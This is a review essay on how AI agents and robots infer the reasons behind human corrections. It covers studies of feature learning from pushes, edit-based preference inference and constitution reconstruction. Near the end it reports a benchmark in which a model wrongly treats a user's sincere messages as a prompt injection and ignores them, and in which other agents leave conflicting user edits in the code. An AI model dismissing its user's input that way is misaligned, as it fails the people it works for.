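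Their 1,859 participants read about an island where purple berries are poisonous to creatures called Glerks, or about a similar danger such as caves with tigers. Each participant wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next "generation" learned about the island only from one of these messages. Over four generations, more and more messages said only "don't eat the purple berries". The original text mentioned no rules or punishments. On a six-point scale, average agreement that eating the berries was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had read that text to 4.32 in the last generation, and agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

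A second study began with berries that Glerks merely find "icky". People who received only the instruction agreed 1.25 points more strongly that the berries were forbidden than people who also received the reason. By the last generation, most also thought the berries were unsafe, though the first generation had not been told this. In another study, the berries were dangerous only to a different species, the Hibbles, but after four generations participants were telling Glerks not to eat them.

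An agent that keeps notes on past corrections, or hands them to another agent, could lose reasons in the same way. "Don't push to main until the release is out" becomes "don't push to main", and the next reader cannot tell that the freeze ended on Friday. The participants were all American adults who passed on a message once, to a stranger who could not ask questions, and Partington and colleagues did not test language models. But the agent can guard against this loss with little effort by writing down the overseer's words and the circumstances along with the rule.

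### When the overseer isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is riskier for an agent to assume a human is teaching than to assume the human is literal. Assuming a teacher still seems natural if people use punishments as messages and expect others to choose examples helpfully.

"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" distinguishes a literal person, who does what is best for the task, from a pedagogic one, who acts to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. In its example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and has to learn from one walk whether grass is fine too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass. If the person takes the pavement, the literal robot lowers the probability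 that grass is fine from 1/2 to 1/3, and the pedagogic robot lowers it from 1/2 to zero. If grass is in fact fine and the person just happened to prefer the pavement that day, the pedagogic robot is now wrongly certain that grass is not fine.

This asymmetry holds in general. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that person H and robot R share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

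The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as a person who doesn't. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a robot that wrongly assumes a person is literal does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes a person is teaching.

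According to the proof, the pedagogic robot still does better than the literal one when people really are teaching, so Milli and Dragan tested this on recorded behavior. In an earlier experiment, sixty participants had moved through small grids of tiles in three colors, and each color could be safe or dangerous. Some played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would see their moves and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's success. The robots had to infer from the moves which colors were safe. Even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant.

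People apparently don't teach the way the pedagogic model assumes. The literal model described 89.7% of the participants who played for themselves better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the gap, because the pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

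Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people made no difference. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's behavior better and still lead to worse inferences. This can happen when the model gets better at predicting reactions that only one candidate reason could explain, where the robot could already infer the reason, but worse at predicting ambiguous ones. A developer who tests an agent only on how well it predicts rejections could therefore choose the wrong model for finding the reasons behind them.

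These results come from demonstrations in toy grids, and nobody has repeated them with rejections of an agent's work. If anything, the case for a literal reading is stronger for rejections, because the overseer didn't choose the example. The agent can take a deletion as a judgment on the email, as Ho and colleagues' participants would expect, without inferring anything from which email it was. It also shouldn't assume that an overseer who minded the tone would have mentioned it.

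When an overseer writes instructions for a new agent and includes a sample of a bad email, the teaching assumption has better grounds because the overseer chose the example. But when researchers gave people a reason to teach, three in ten still behaved more like people who weren't teaching. If the sample seems to imply that everything milder is allowed, the agent should check with the overseer before acting on that inference.

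## When the true reason is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule only compares the candidate reasons with each other, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. Suppose the overseer in the email example deletes a draft that has all four features. This had a 2% chance under every candidate, so the agent's probabilities don't change. If the overseer deletes four such drafts in a row, the chance of that is about one in six million under every candidate, but the probabilities stay the same and still add up to 1. The overseer is almost certainly objecting to something the agent hasn't considered, such as a customer's unpaid bills.

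Robotics researchers studied this failure closely before language-model agents existed, using robots that people correct by hand.

### How a robot learns from a push

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and a person beside it pushes the arm down because they think the mug is too high. Robots traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to their planned path as soon as the person let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as evidence of how the person wants the task done.

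Their robot scores every possible path by a few features, such as the mug's height above the table or its distance from a laptop:

score(path) = θ₁ · feature₁(path) + θ₂ · feature₂(path) + …

The weights θ determine how much each feature raises or lowers a path's score, and the robot follows the highest-scoring path. A candidate reason is therefore a set of weights, and the hypothesis space contains every weighting of the listed features and nothing else.

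When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends in place. It treats the bent path as the one the person wanted and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The number α controls how much the robot learns from one push. Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule by assuming, as in the reward-rational model, that people usually choose the better option. But the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. After updating them, it replans the rest of the movement.

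Suppose α is 0.5, and the robot starts with no preference about height and a slight preference for keeping away from the laptop. The person pushes the arm down, but the arm also swings toward the laptop.

| | Height above the table | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pushed path | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Old weight | 0 | 0.1 |
| New weight | −0.2 | −0.05 |

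The robot now prefers to carry the mug lower, as the person intended, but it has also learned a slight, unintended preference for carrying coffee near the laptop.

In one study, ten participants used less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot than correcting one that returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They didn't find it more predictable, and one participant thought that a hard enough push made it "fall into another mode". Each task had only one weight to learn, so the problem in the table didn't arise. The researchers had also given the robot the right feature in advance.

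### Updating one feature at a time

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm in a way that changes only one feature, so most pushes change several. In 2018, the same group proposed having the robot assume that the person meant to change one feature and update only the one that changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.4 and distance by 0.3, so the robot would learn to carry the mug lower and keep its preference about the laptop. The next push can change a different feature.

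Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of this method in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. They first tested it on a simulated person who wanted the mug lower but tended to accidentally pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one. The two methods did equally well with a simulated person whose corrections were perfect.

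Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, a robot that updated one feature at a time ended up with weights closer to the correct ones than a robot that updated everything. When only the height was wrong, it was better at preserving the correct angle but ended up further from the right height. This may be because it learned nothing about height whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

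In both tasks, the one-feature robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But correcting it took no less time or force. The evidence therefore supports the method mainly as a way to avoid learning the wrong thing from a correction. It would do this less well for an email agent, because the biggest change in an edit is often not the most important one. For example, an overseer may rewrite the whole greeting and delete a single price, even though the price matters more.

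People also push a robot to fix the side effects of an earlier push, and a robot that interprets each push separately will mistake the fix for a new preference. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets the pushes together as a sequence instead. An email agent could likewise wait to infer a reason until the overseer has finished editing, since the overseer may reverse some of the first changes.

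The timing of a correction is also evidence. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to build two kinds of preference pairs. One kind prefers the corrected path to the one it replaced. The other compares moments before the correction, assuming the robot's behavior was getting worse. The first kind was better for inferring the person's goal, and the second was good for predicting corrections. Combining them worked well for both purposes, even with people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

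### Noticing that no known feature fits

All these methods still attribute every correction to a feature on the robot's list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry things lower. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because height may well be the known feature that the push changed most.

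Bobu and colleagues' solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about. If the person had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = *k* / (2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²))

Here *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the gentlest equivalent, and *k* is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. Suppose the person can push sideways and down, and only downward force changes the height. A push of 4 units sideways and 3 down has a squared length of 25. Pushing only down, with 3 units, would have changed the height just as much with a squared length of 9, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If the sideways force had been only 0.5 units, β̂ would have been 4.

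In the reward-rational model, a low β means that the person is choosing almost at random. Bobu and colleagues instead take it to mean that the person probably has a good reason that the robot can't represent. They use recorded pushes to estimate how likely a given β̂ is when the person is correcting a known feature and when they aren't. The robot then learns less from a push that probably concerns something else, and nothing if it is certain that the push does.

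They first recorded pushes from 12 people correcting a cup's height, angle or distance from the person. They then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. It was close to zero when the robot didn't know the feature being corrected, and significantly higher when it did. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones considerably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a lot that wasn't true.

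In a second study, 12 participants corrected the robot during four tasks, two of which concerned a feature it lacked. In those two, the robot that checked for efficiency stayed significantly closer to the desired path than one that learned from every push. There was no measurable difference in the two tasks where it had the right feature, so the check didn't prevent it from learning. Participants noticed less unintended learning from the robot that checked, but they didn't think it understood the task any better. That makes sense, because avoiding a wrong inference didn't teach it what they wanted.

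The check depends on people pushing efficiently. If someone who wants the mug lower pushes clumsily, the robot may mistake the push for an objection that is not among its candidates, and it will then learn too little from the correction.

An email agent could apply a similar check to edits. If the only reason it can think of is that the greeting was too formal, but the overseer has reordered every paragraph, that reason doesn't explain most of the overseer's effort. The agent can't make this check after a bare "no", because deleting a draft takes the same effort whatever the reason.

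The agent can still add a candidate called "none of these". Suppose this candidate has a starting probability of 10% and, under it, any email has a 30% chance of rejection. If the overseer deletes an email that has all four features, the candidate's probability rises to 63%, and after a second such deletion it rises to 96%. Adding the candidate hardly interferes with ordinary learning. In the earlier calculation, its probability would have fallen from 10% to 8% after the informal, unread email.

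### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects it is missing a feature can ask a person to teach it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes one method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, first published in 2021. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this in other directions.

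A small neural network learns a function φ whose value falls along each trace. For any two positions *s* and *s*′ on a trace, with *s* coming first, training raises the probability

P(*s* has more of the feature than *s*′) = exp(φ(*s*)) / (exp(φ(*s*)) + exp(φ(*s*′)))

A trace with 31 positions, about the average in the experiments, provides 465 such comparisons. Training also encourages the function to give all the starting points the same value, and likewise all the end points. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the push it couldn't explain earlier.

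Bobu and colleagues found that an expert could teach simple features, such as distance from the table, with about four traces. A more complex feature, which penalized passing over or between two objects, needed more traces. Twelve people new to the method gave ten traces for each of three features, using a mouse in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than the expert's but much better than random ones.

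The researchers also compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole scoring rule from an expert's complete demonstrations. When one feature was missing, Feature Expansive Reward Learning came closer to the true rule on all three tasks, even with the novices' features. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the novices' features gave no reliable advantage.

This is good evidence that people can teach a feature if they know what it is. But the researchers told participants, most of whom had a technical background, which feature to teach. Someone who intervenes because a movement feels uncomfortable may not know where to start a trace, since comfort doesn't vary from place to place in any obvious way.

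### Language models that propose the missing feature

People can often name a feature more easily than they can demonstrate it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit a robot's list of features after a correction in everyday language. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model checks whether the current features already cover this. If they don't, it proposes distance from the laptop as a new feature and writes the code to calculate it. It can then broaden the feature to all electronics and remove features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a bowl. The robot separately learns how much weight to give each feature from demonstrations.

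An older method, ALGAE, can only add features. In a simple grid world, where the worst possible path scores 0 and the best scores 1, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the robot lacked a feature, but 0.59 when the robot had the right feature and needed to apply it more broadly. FLEX did better overall, including in a study with a real robot and people's own wording. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is old as of 2026, so a current model might do better still.

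The person in this example named both the laptop and the danger. A silent push identifies neither, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) show in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They placed a cup beside a laptop and gave several learning programs traces in which the arm moved away from both. Only the laptop mattered, but all of the programs learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had stood.

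Ngui and colleagues then kept the robot's movement fixed and moved the laptop. Nothing else changed, so only the laptop's position could explain why the movement had become acceptable. One program, which received the arm's position relative to each object, learned nearly the right feature. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the network from Feature Expansive Reward Learning didn't connect the feature with the laptop at all. The researchers generated the traces themselves, so it isn't clear how well ordinary users would generate them. But the method uses the near-miss principle, and an email agent could apply it by trying the same draft with a different customer.

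A robot can also ask for help in plain language. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are deliberately controlling it. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This helps with features the robot can already measure, but it will miss variation in a feature it doesn't measure.

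### Whether a wider hypothesis space solves the problem

A language model can put almost any reason into words, so it would readily suggest that the person who pushed the arm away wanted more room. This largely solves the problem of missing vocabulary, but makes it harder to notice when the true reason is still missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight human clumsiness if one of its hypotheses happens to explain the push fairly well. They expect this to happen more often with a more expressive hypothesis space. Each correction may then fit some hypothesis, and it becomes clear only after many corrections that no single hypothesis fits them all.

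As a rough calculation, suppose every irrelevant feature has an even chance of appearing in any email, whatever the verdict. After five verdicts, about one irrelevant feature in 32 will match all of them by coincidence. An email agent that considers four irrelevant features will usually find no false match, but one that considers 10,000, which is easy for a language model, will find about 310. The first agent would probably notice that nothing fits, while the second could choose one of its false matches and explain it convincingly.

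Including "none of these" as a candidate doesn't prevent the agent from becoming overconfident in a wrong reason if new reasons start with too high a probability. Suppose the overseer has deleted two emails that had all four required features, and a language model generates a new explanation, that both mentioned a weekday. If weekdays were the reason, the overseer would very likely have deleted both. If the agent gives this explanation the same 10% starting probability as "none of these", the probability that the overseer objects to weekdays rises to about 91%. If the agent instead starts it at one in 10,000, to reflect how many similar explanations the model could have generated, it rises to only about 1%, and "none of these" remains by far the most likely candidate.

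Choosing that starting probability is difficult. A language model's knowledge of offices helps distinguish more plausible reasons from less plausible ones. For example, a rule about prices should start with a higher probability than one about weekdays. But how fluently a model can explain a reason is a poor guide to its probability, because a model can fluently explain almost any reason.

A better test is for the agent to write the reason down and use it to predict verdicts it hasn't seen. Each new verdict should eliminate about half of the coincidental matches, so about nine more verdicts would probably remove all 310. If the agent revises its reason after every failed prediction, it will always have one that fits the past verdicts and never discover that it is missing something. It should count those revisions as evidence for "none of these".

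Asking is usually faster, but an overseer who approves permission prompts out of habit might just as readily confirm a plausible explanation that the agent suggests. An agent that suspects it is missing the reason should therefore ask what was wrong before it offers a guess.

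## Inferring written reasons from edits and choices

A language model can write a candidate reason as a sentence, such as "this user wants short emails", and then follow it in its next draft. The overseer can read and correct a sentence much more easily than a list of numerical weights. Researchers have had models infer such sentences from edits, choices between two outputs, and comments. Researchers can fairly easily measure whether an inferred sentence predicts what people do next, but it is much harder to find out whether it was their reason.

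### Asking a model to explain an edit

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed an early version of this idea. Their framework, PRELUDE, describes a writing assistant whose user edits each draft before using it. It assumes that a hidden preference drives all of the user's edits, and that this preference varies with the context. For example, the user may want an informal tone for friends and a formal one for colleagues. The assistant tries to minimize the total amount of editing over *T* drafts:

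total cost = Σ Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*′ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*

Here *y*ₜ is the draft and *y*′ₜ is the user's version. The edit distance between them, Δ, is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

For each new document, Gao and colleagues' algorithm, CIPHER, finds the most similar past documents and looks up the preference it inferred for each. If there are several, the model merges them into one short description. It then writes a draft that follows the result. If the user edits the draft, the model compares the two versions and writes down the preference that would best explain the changes, which CIPHER stores. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it just used, because asking the model to explain an edit that never happened would lead it to infer, wrongly, that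 the user has no preference.

CIPHER prompts the model to describe the user's "writing style and formatting" preferences and to name only those that are widely used. This keeps its answers sensible but limits the reasons it can infer. If an overseer deleted a price because only the sales team may quote prices, CIPHER would probably record a preference for brevity.

In the experiments, GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The assistant summarized 200 documents in one task and wrote 200 emails from notes in the other. The simulated user had a different preference for each kind of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and the assistant didn't know which kind it had. The table shows the total editing in tokens and how often the inferred preference was closer to the true one than to the preferences for other kinds of document. Chance accuracy is 20% for summaries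 and 25% for emails. MPNET and BERT are models for measuring how similar documents are.

| Method | Summaries: tokens edited | Summaries: right preference | Emails: tokens edited | Emails: right preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One preference, inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 22% | 24,562 | 26% |
| Past edits shown as examples (MPNET) | 38,560 | – | 32,405 | – |
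| CIPHER, five past documents (MPNET) | 32,974 | 48% | 10,058 | 47% |
| CIPHER, five past documents (BERT) | 35,811 | 48% | 8,391 | 36% |
| CIPHER, one past document (BERT) | 37,637 | 57% | 12,634 | 49% |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

The best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. However, of the four versions Gao and colleagues tested, the one that most often identified the right preference needed the most editing in both tasks. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so this ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that more accurate descriptions of preferences led to less editing. In the email task, only about 26% of the past documents that CIPHER retrieved were of the same kind as the new one, about what random selection would give. Much of the reduction in email editing probably came from preferences that suited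 several kinds of email, such as getting to the point.

Applying one preference everywhere was worse than learning nothing in the summary task, where it increased editing by 35%.

Gao and colleagues found that CIPHER's failures on summaries came most often from the step in which the model explains an edit. For Reddit posts, the user wanted stories addressed to "you", but the model often inferred only a preference for storytelling. Merging several inferred preferences made this worse, because the merged description tended to be more general than the ones it came from.

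A small test with people gave similar results. In 73.3% of comparisons, the seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those from the method that shows past edits as examples. They preferred CIPHER's summaries to those based on the true preference in only 23.7% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues told the evaluators which preference to apply, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER would infer preferences that people actually hold.

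An edit also reflects the draft the user started from. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out that a poor first draft can limit the quality of the final text. Its method, PROSE, learns from texts that users write themselves and has the model refine its description of their preferences. Combined with writing examples in the prompt, PROSE improved on CIPHER by 47%. But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) argues that making people write summaries from scratch is likely to worsen their experience. The agent is also of little use to overseers if they have to write the email themselves.

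Developers can also train a model on the edits without putting any reason into words. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyzes several ways of doing this and finds that none is always best.

### Recovering a standard from many choices

When people choose between two finished outputs, there is no edit to explain. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover the standard behind many such choices at once. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge outputs. Findeis and colleagues reverse this by starting with the judgments and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

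maximize agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)) over all lists *c* with at most *n* principles

Here *p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices that model M makes when it follows list *c*. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The algorithm searches for a good list in four stages:

1. **Propose.** The model looks at one preference pair at a time and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
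2. **Cluster.** The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random.
3. **Test.** The model applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers whether it favors one output, favors the other, or isn't relevant.
4. **Select.** The algorithm drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It then keeps the *n* principles with the most correct predictions after subtracting the incorrect ones.

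This method can keep a principle that fails to predict some choices, so a few careless choices do little harm. When Findeis and colleagues left out the later stages, which test principles and filter them by the results, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

To test whether the method can recover a known standard, they created 30 pairs from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched these rules. They also reversed all the human choices taken from AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between model answers, so that GPT-4o couldn't succeed by following its default preferences. Without a list of principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a list inferred from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices on 65 new pairs. The list clearly helped, but a reversed standard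 is fairly easy to put into words, since "choose the less helpful answer" covers much of it.

One principle the method tested was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It correctly predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to in each of two large datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Hardly anyone would give this as their reason. People may have chosen longer answers because they wanted more detail. If so, the method found a feature that correlates with people's choices but missed the principle behind them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people used any of the recovered principles when choosing.

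### When different lists predict equally well

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined how much such a list explains. They showed that a list's accuracy can't establish which principles people used. They didn't ask the people who made the choices for their reasons either, so their results don't identify those principles.

DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini each inferred a list of preferences from the same PRISM conversations. The lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, but they had little in common. DeepSeek's list included preferences for answers that express understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character, while GPT-4o-mini's included preferences for answers that invite the user to elaborate or give practical advice about cash flow.

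These lists may each capture a different part of what people wanted, rather than offer rival explanations of the same choices. An accuracy of 66% is only 16 points better than guessing, and if the two lists made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only about 55% of pairs.

Different explanations can also fit every choice. Suppose a person overseeing an AI email agent has always picked the shorter of two drafts, and only the longer draft has ever quoted a price. "Prefer the shorter draft" and "prefer the draft without a price" then predict every choice correctly. More pairs like these wouldn't distinguish these explanations, but a pair in which only the shorter draft quotes a price would.

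A list of correct principles may still not determine the choice. Suppose the overseer prefers emails that are formal, short and free of prices. One draft is formal and short but quotes a price, while the other is chatty and long but quotes no price. A majority vote among the principles picks the draft with the price, which would be a serious mistake if leaving out prices matters most.

Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters, using six models and three datasets. They had a language model choose between outputs with the list of principles in its prompt, and compared its choices with a majority vote among the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of new pairs. The model was right 64.5% of the time and the vote 60.7%. The model can do better because it can select the principles that matter and fill gaps with its own preferences, but then some of its accuracy doesn't come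 from the list. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment with the unreversed AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o did about as well without a list as with one.

Models also differ in how they apply the same principle. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of outputs, they favored the same one 72.2% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, it favored the same output in 80.5% of such cases. An overseer who approves "be considerate" may therefore have a different rule in mind from the one the agent will follow, and the agent's rule may change when the developer replaces the model.

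Clifford and colleagues had some success with clearer principles. Their revised method, ICAI+, drops weak candidate principles early and has the model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing where they succeed and fail. Agreement between the model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and the vote became almost as accurate as the model (64.6% against 65.5%). But agreement between different models hardly changed. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging unstable cases for people to examine. This would also be a sensible way for an agent to decide when to ask its overseer.

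### What people's own justifications add

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a plausible but wrong guess about a reviewer's reason. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two answers politely ask what this means. The human reviewer preferred the longer one, and their written justification was about tone. They found the shorter answer dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. Without that justification, it would be natural to infer that the reviewer wanted more detail, since the longer answer names the exact words it can't interpret.

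Grounded Constitutional AI builds half of its list of principles from the justifications people give for their choices. A language model rewrites each justification as a general principle, the method clusters similar principles, and the model summarizes the five most central ones in each cluster. The method then keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. The other half of the list comes from survey answers about how AI should behave in general, because people rarely mention a danger that doesn't arise in the conversation they are judging.

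Bell and colleagues showed 51 people two lists of ten principles, one from this method and one from Inverse Constitutional AI. For personal use, 41 preferred this method's list and 10 preferred the other. Participants also favored this method's list on moral grounding, by 43 to 2 with 6 ties, and on whether a diverse community could accept it, by 25 to 10 with 16 ties.

This doesn't show that the justifications made the difference. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the new list, and those themes came mainly from the survey half. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers but 0.7% of the justifications. When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, most questions showed no clear difference, and the older method's principles scored slightly higher on fairness.

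The participants also chose the list they liked, but an inferred reason is correct only if it matches what the original reviewers had in mind. To test this directly, researchers could infer principles from the same choices with and without the justifications, then ask those reviewers which principles they recognize. Until someone runs that test, the nonsense-word example is better evidence for collecting justifications than the survey, even though it is a single case.

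Asking for a justification is still useful because it can rule out explanations that the choice alone leaves open. But even a sincere justification may not be the real cause of the decision, as with the draft deleted late on a Friday.

### From comments to measures of behavior

An overseer who comments on an agent's work usually describes one incident. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns such comments into measures that can apply to other tasks. In one example, a web agent had to compare the iPhone 14 Pro with the iPhone 15 Pro but clicked on the iPhone 16 Pro Max. The reviewer commented that the agent hadn't used the drop-down menu to choose the right phones.

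AutoLibra's language model splits each comment into points, links each point to the behavior it describes, and marks it as praise or criticism. Another model groups similar points into measures. The comment about the phones became part of "element interaction accuracy", which covers whether the agent uses the right links, buttons and menus. Each measure has a definition and examples of good and bad behavior. A model then rates an agent's work on each measure as good, bad or not applicable.

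Zhu and colleagues check whether the measures reflect what people care about by calculating coverage, the share of people's points that match one of the ratings, and redundancy, the share of ratings that match nothing people mentioned. The best coverage was 60% for agents in simulated social situations and 88% on two web-browsing benchmarks. Coverage was less than 5% lower on comments that AutoLibra hadn't used to create the measures. Removing the examples of good and bad behavior reduced coverage by up to 30% on one dataset, which is another reason to store the original incident along with the rule.

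Redundancy is harder to interpret because reviewers gave one comment per task. If a reviewer didn't mention a rating, they may not care about what it measures, or they may have noticed a fault and left it out.

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) report that people fully agreed with 95% of the models' links between comments and behavior, 92% of the ratings, and 90% of the matches used to calculate coverage. They didn't check the grouping step, which decides how far a comment applies, because it would have taken too long. If the agent clicked on the wrong phone because it had misread the request, grouping the comment under a measure about buttons and menus records the wrong reason, and an agent that improves on that measure may keep comparing the wrong phones.

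The measures can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues used them to improve a model's performance in a text-based puzzle game by over 20% in three rounds, with comments on only 18 attempts per round. But five of the paper's authors wrote the comments for most of the datasets, following instructions to name specific behaviors. Such comments give AutoLibra much more information than an overseer's "no, not like that."

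### When the edit is itself a mistake

PRELUDE treats the user's version as the better one, but people also make bad edits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a user's edits may be inconsistent with their preference. In software, a bad edit can leave the agent working with broken code. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users had changed the code themselves in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions. They built SWE-Touch to test what agents do when such a change conflicts with the task.

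The main test uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Tan and colleagues ran three models on each task to find the code that mattered most for the repair. A separate agent then wrote a small edit to that code, averaging seven lines, based on a plausible misunderstanding of the task. The edit was meant neither to fix the bug nor to work when combined with the correct repair. Of the 192 edits the agent produced, 150 met both conditions. The other 42 also failed to fix the bug, but they changed the code so much that the correct repair no longer applied cleanly. The remaining eight tasks had only a message.

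When the agent being tested reaches the relevant code, the system inserts the edit and sends a message from a simulated user who sincerely believes the edit is right. This can happen up to three times, and the user becomes more insistent each time.

Across nine models, the edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. Tan and colleagues also gave seven of the models small edits that helped with the repair but didn't complete it. These changed the average success rate by only 0.1 points, compared with a fall of 7.2 points for the harmful edits, so the interruption itself wasn't the problem. In a test with four models, inserting the code without a message lowered every model's success rate, while sending only the messages had little consistent effect,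 so the user's persuasion wasn't the main cause either.

Tan and colleagues examined all 526 runs that failed on a task the same model had solved without the edit. In 63.3% of them, the conflicting behavior from the user's edit was still in the code at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something wrong, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the problem. GPT 5.5 assigned these labels, and two independent passes agreed on 93.9% of the runs. Models that more often removed or revised the edit in these failed runs tended to lose less performance overall.

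In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, had a bug that made it save a renamed record to the wrong database. The correct repair adds a single argument so that the program uses the right database. The user's edit made the program skip the renaming on every database except the default. GLM 5.1 added the missing argument but left the user's lines in place, so the program never reached the repair on the other databases.

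If an agent treated this edit as a statement of intent, it would conclude that the user wants renaming only on the default database, when the user wanted it to work on the others too. An edit shows what someone thought would achieve their goal, so it depends on both their goal and their beliefs about the code. With a method like CIPHER, the agent could also store the mistaken preference and apply it to later database tasks, even after someone had fixed the original bug.

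Distrusting the user isn't enough either. On another Django task, Claude Opus 4.8 interpreted the messages as a prompt injection, an attempt to slip it unauthorized instructions. It ignored the messages and wrote the correct repair, but it left three copies of the user's code in the file, and the repair failed.

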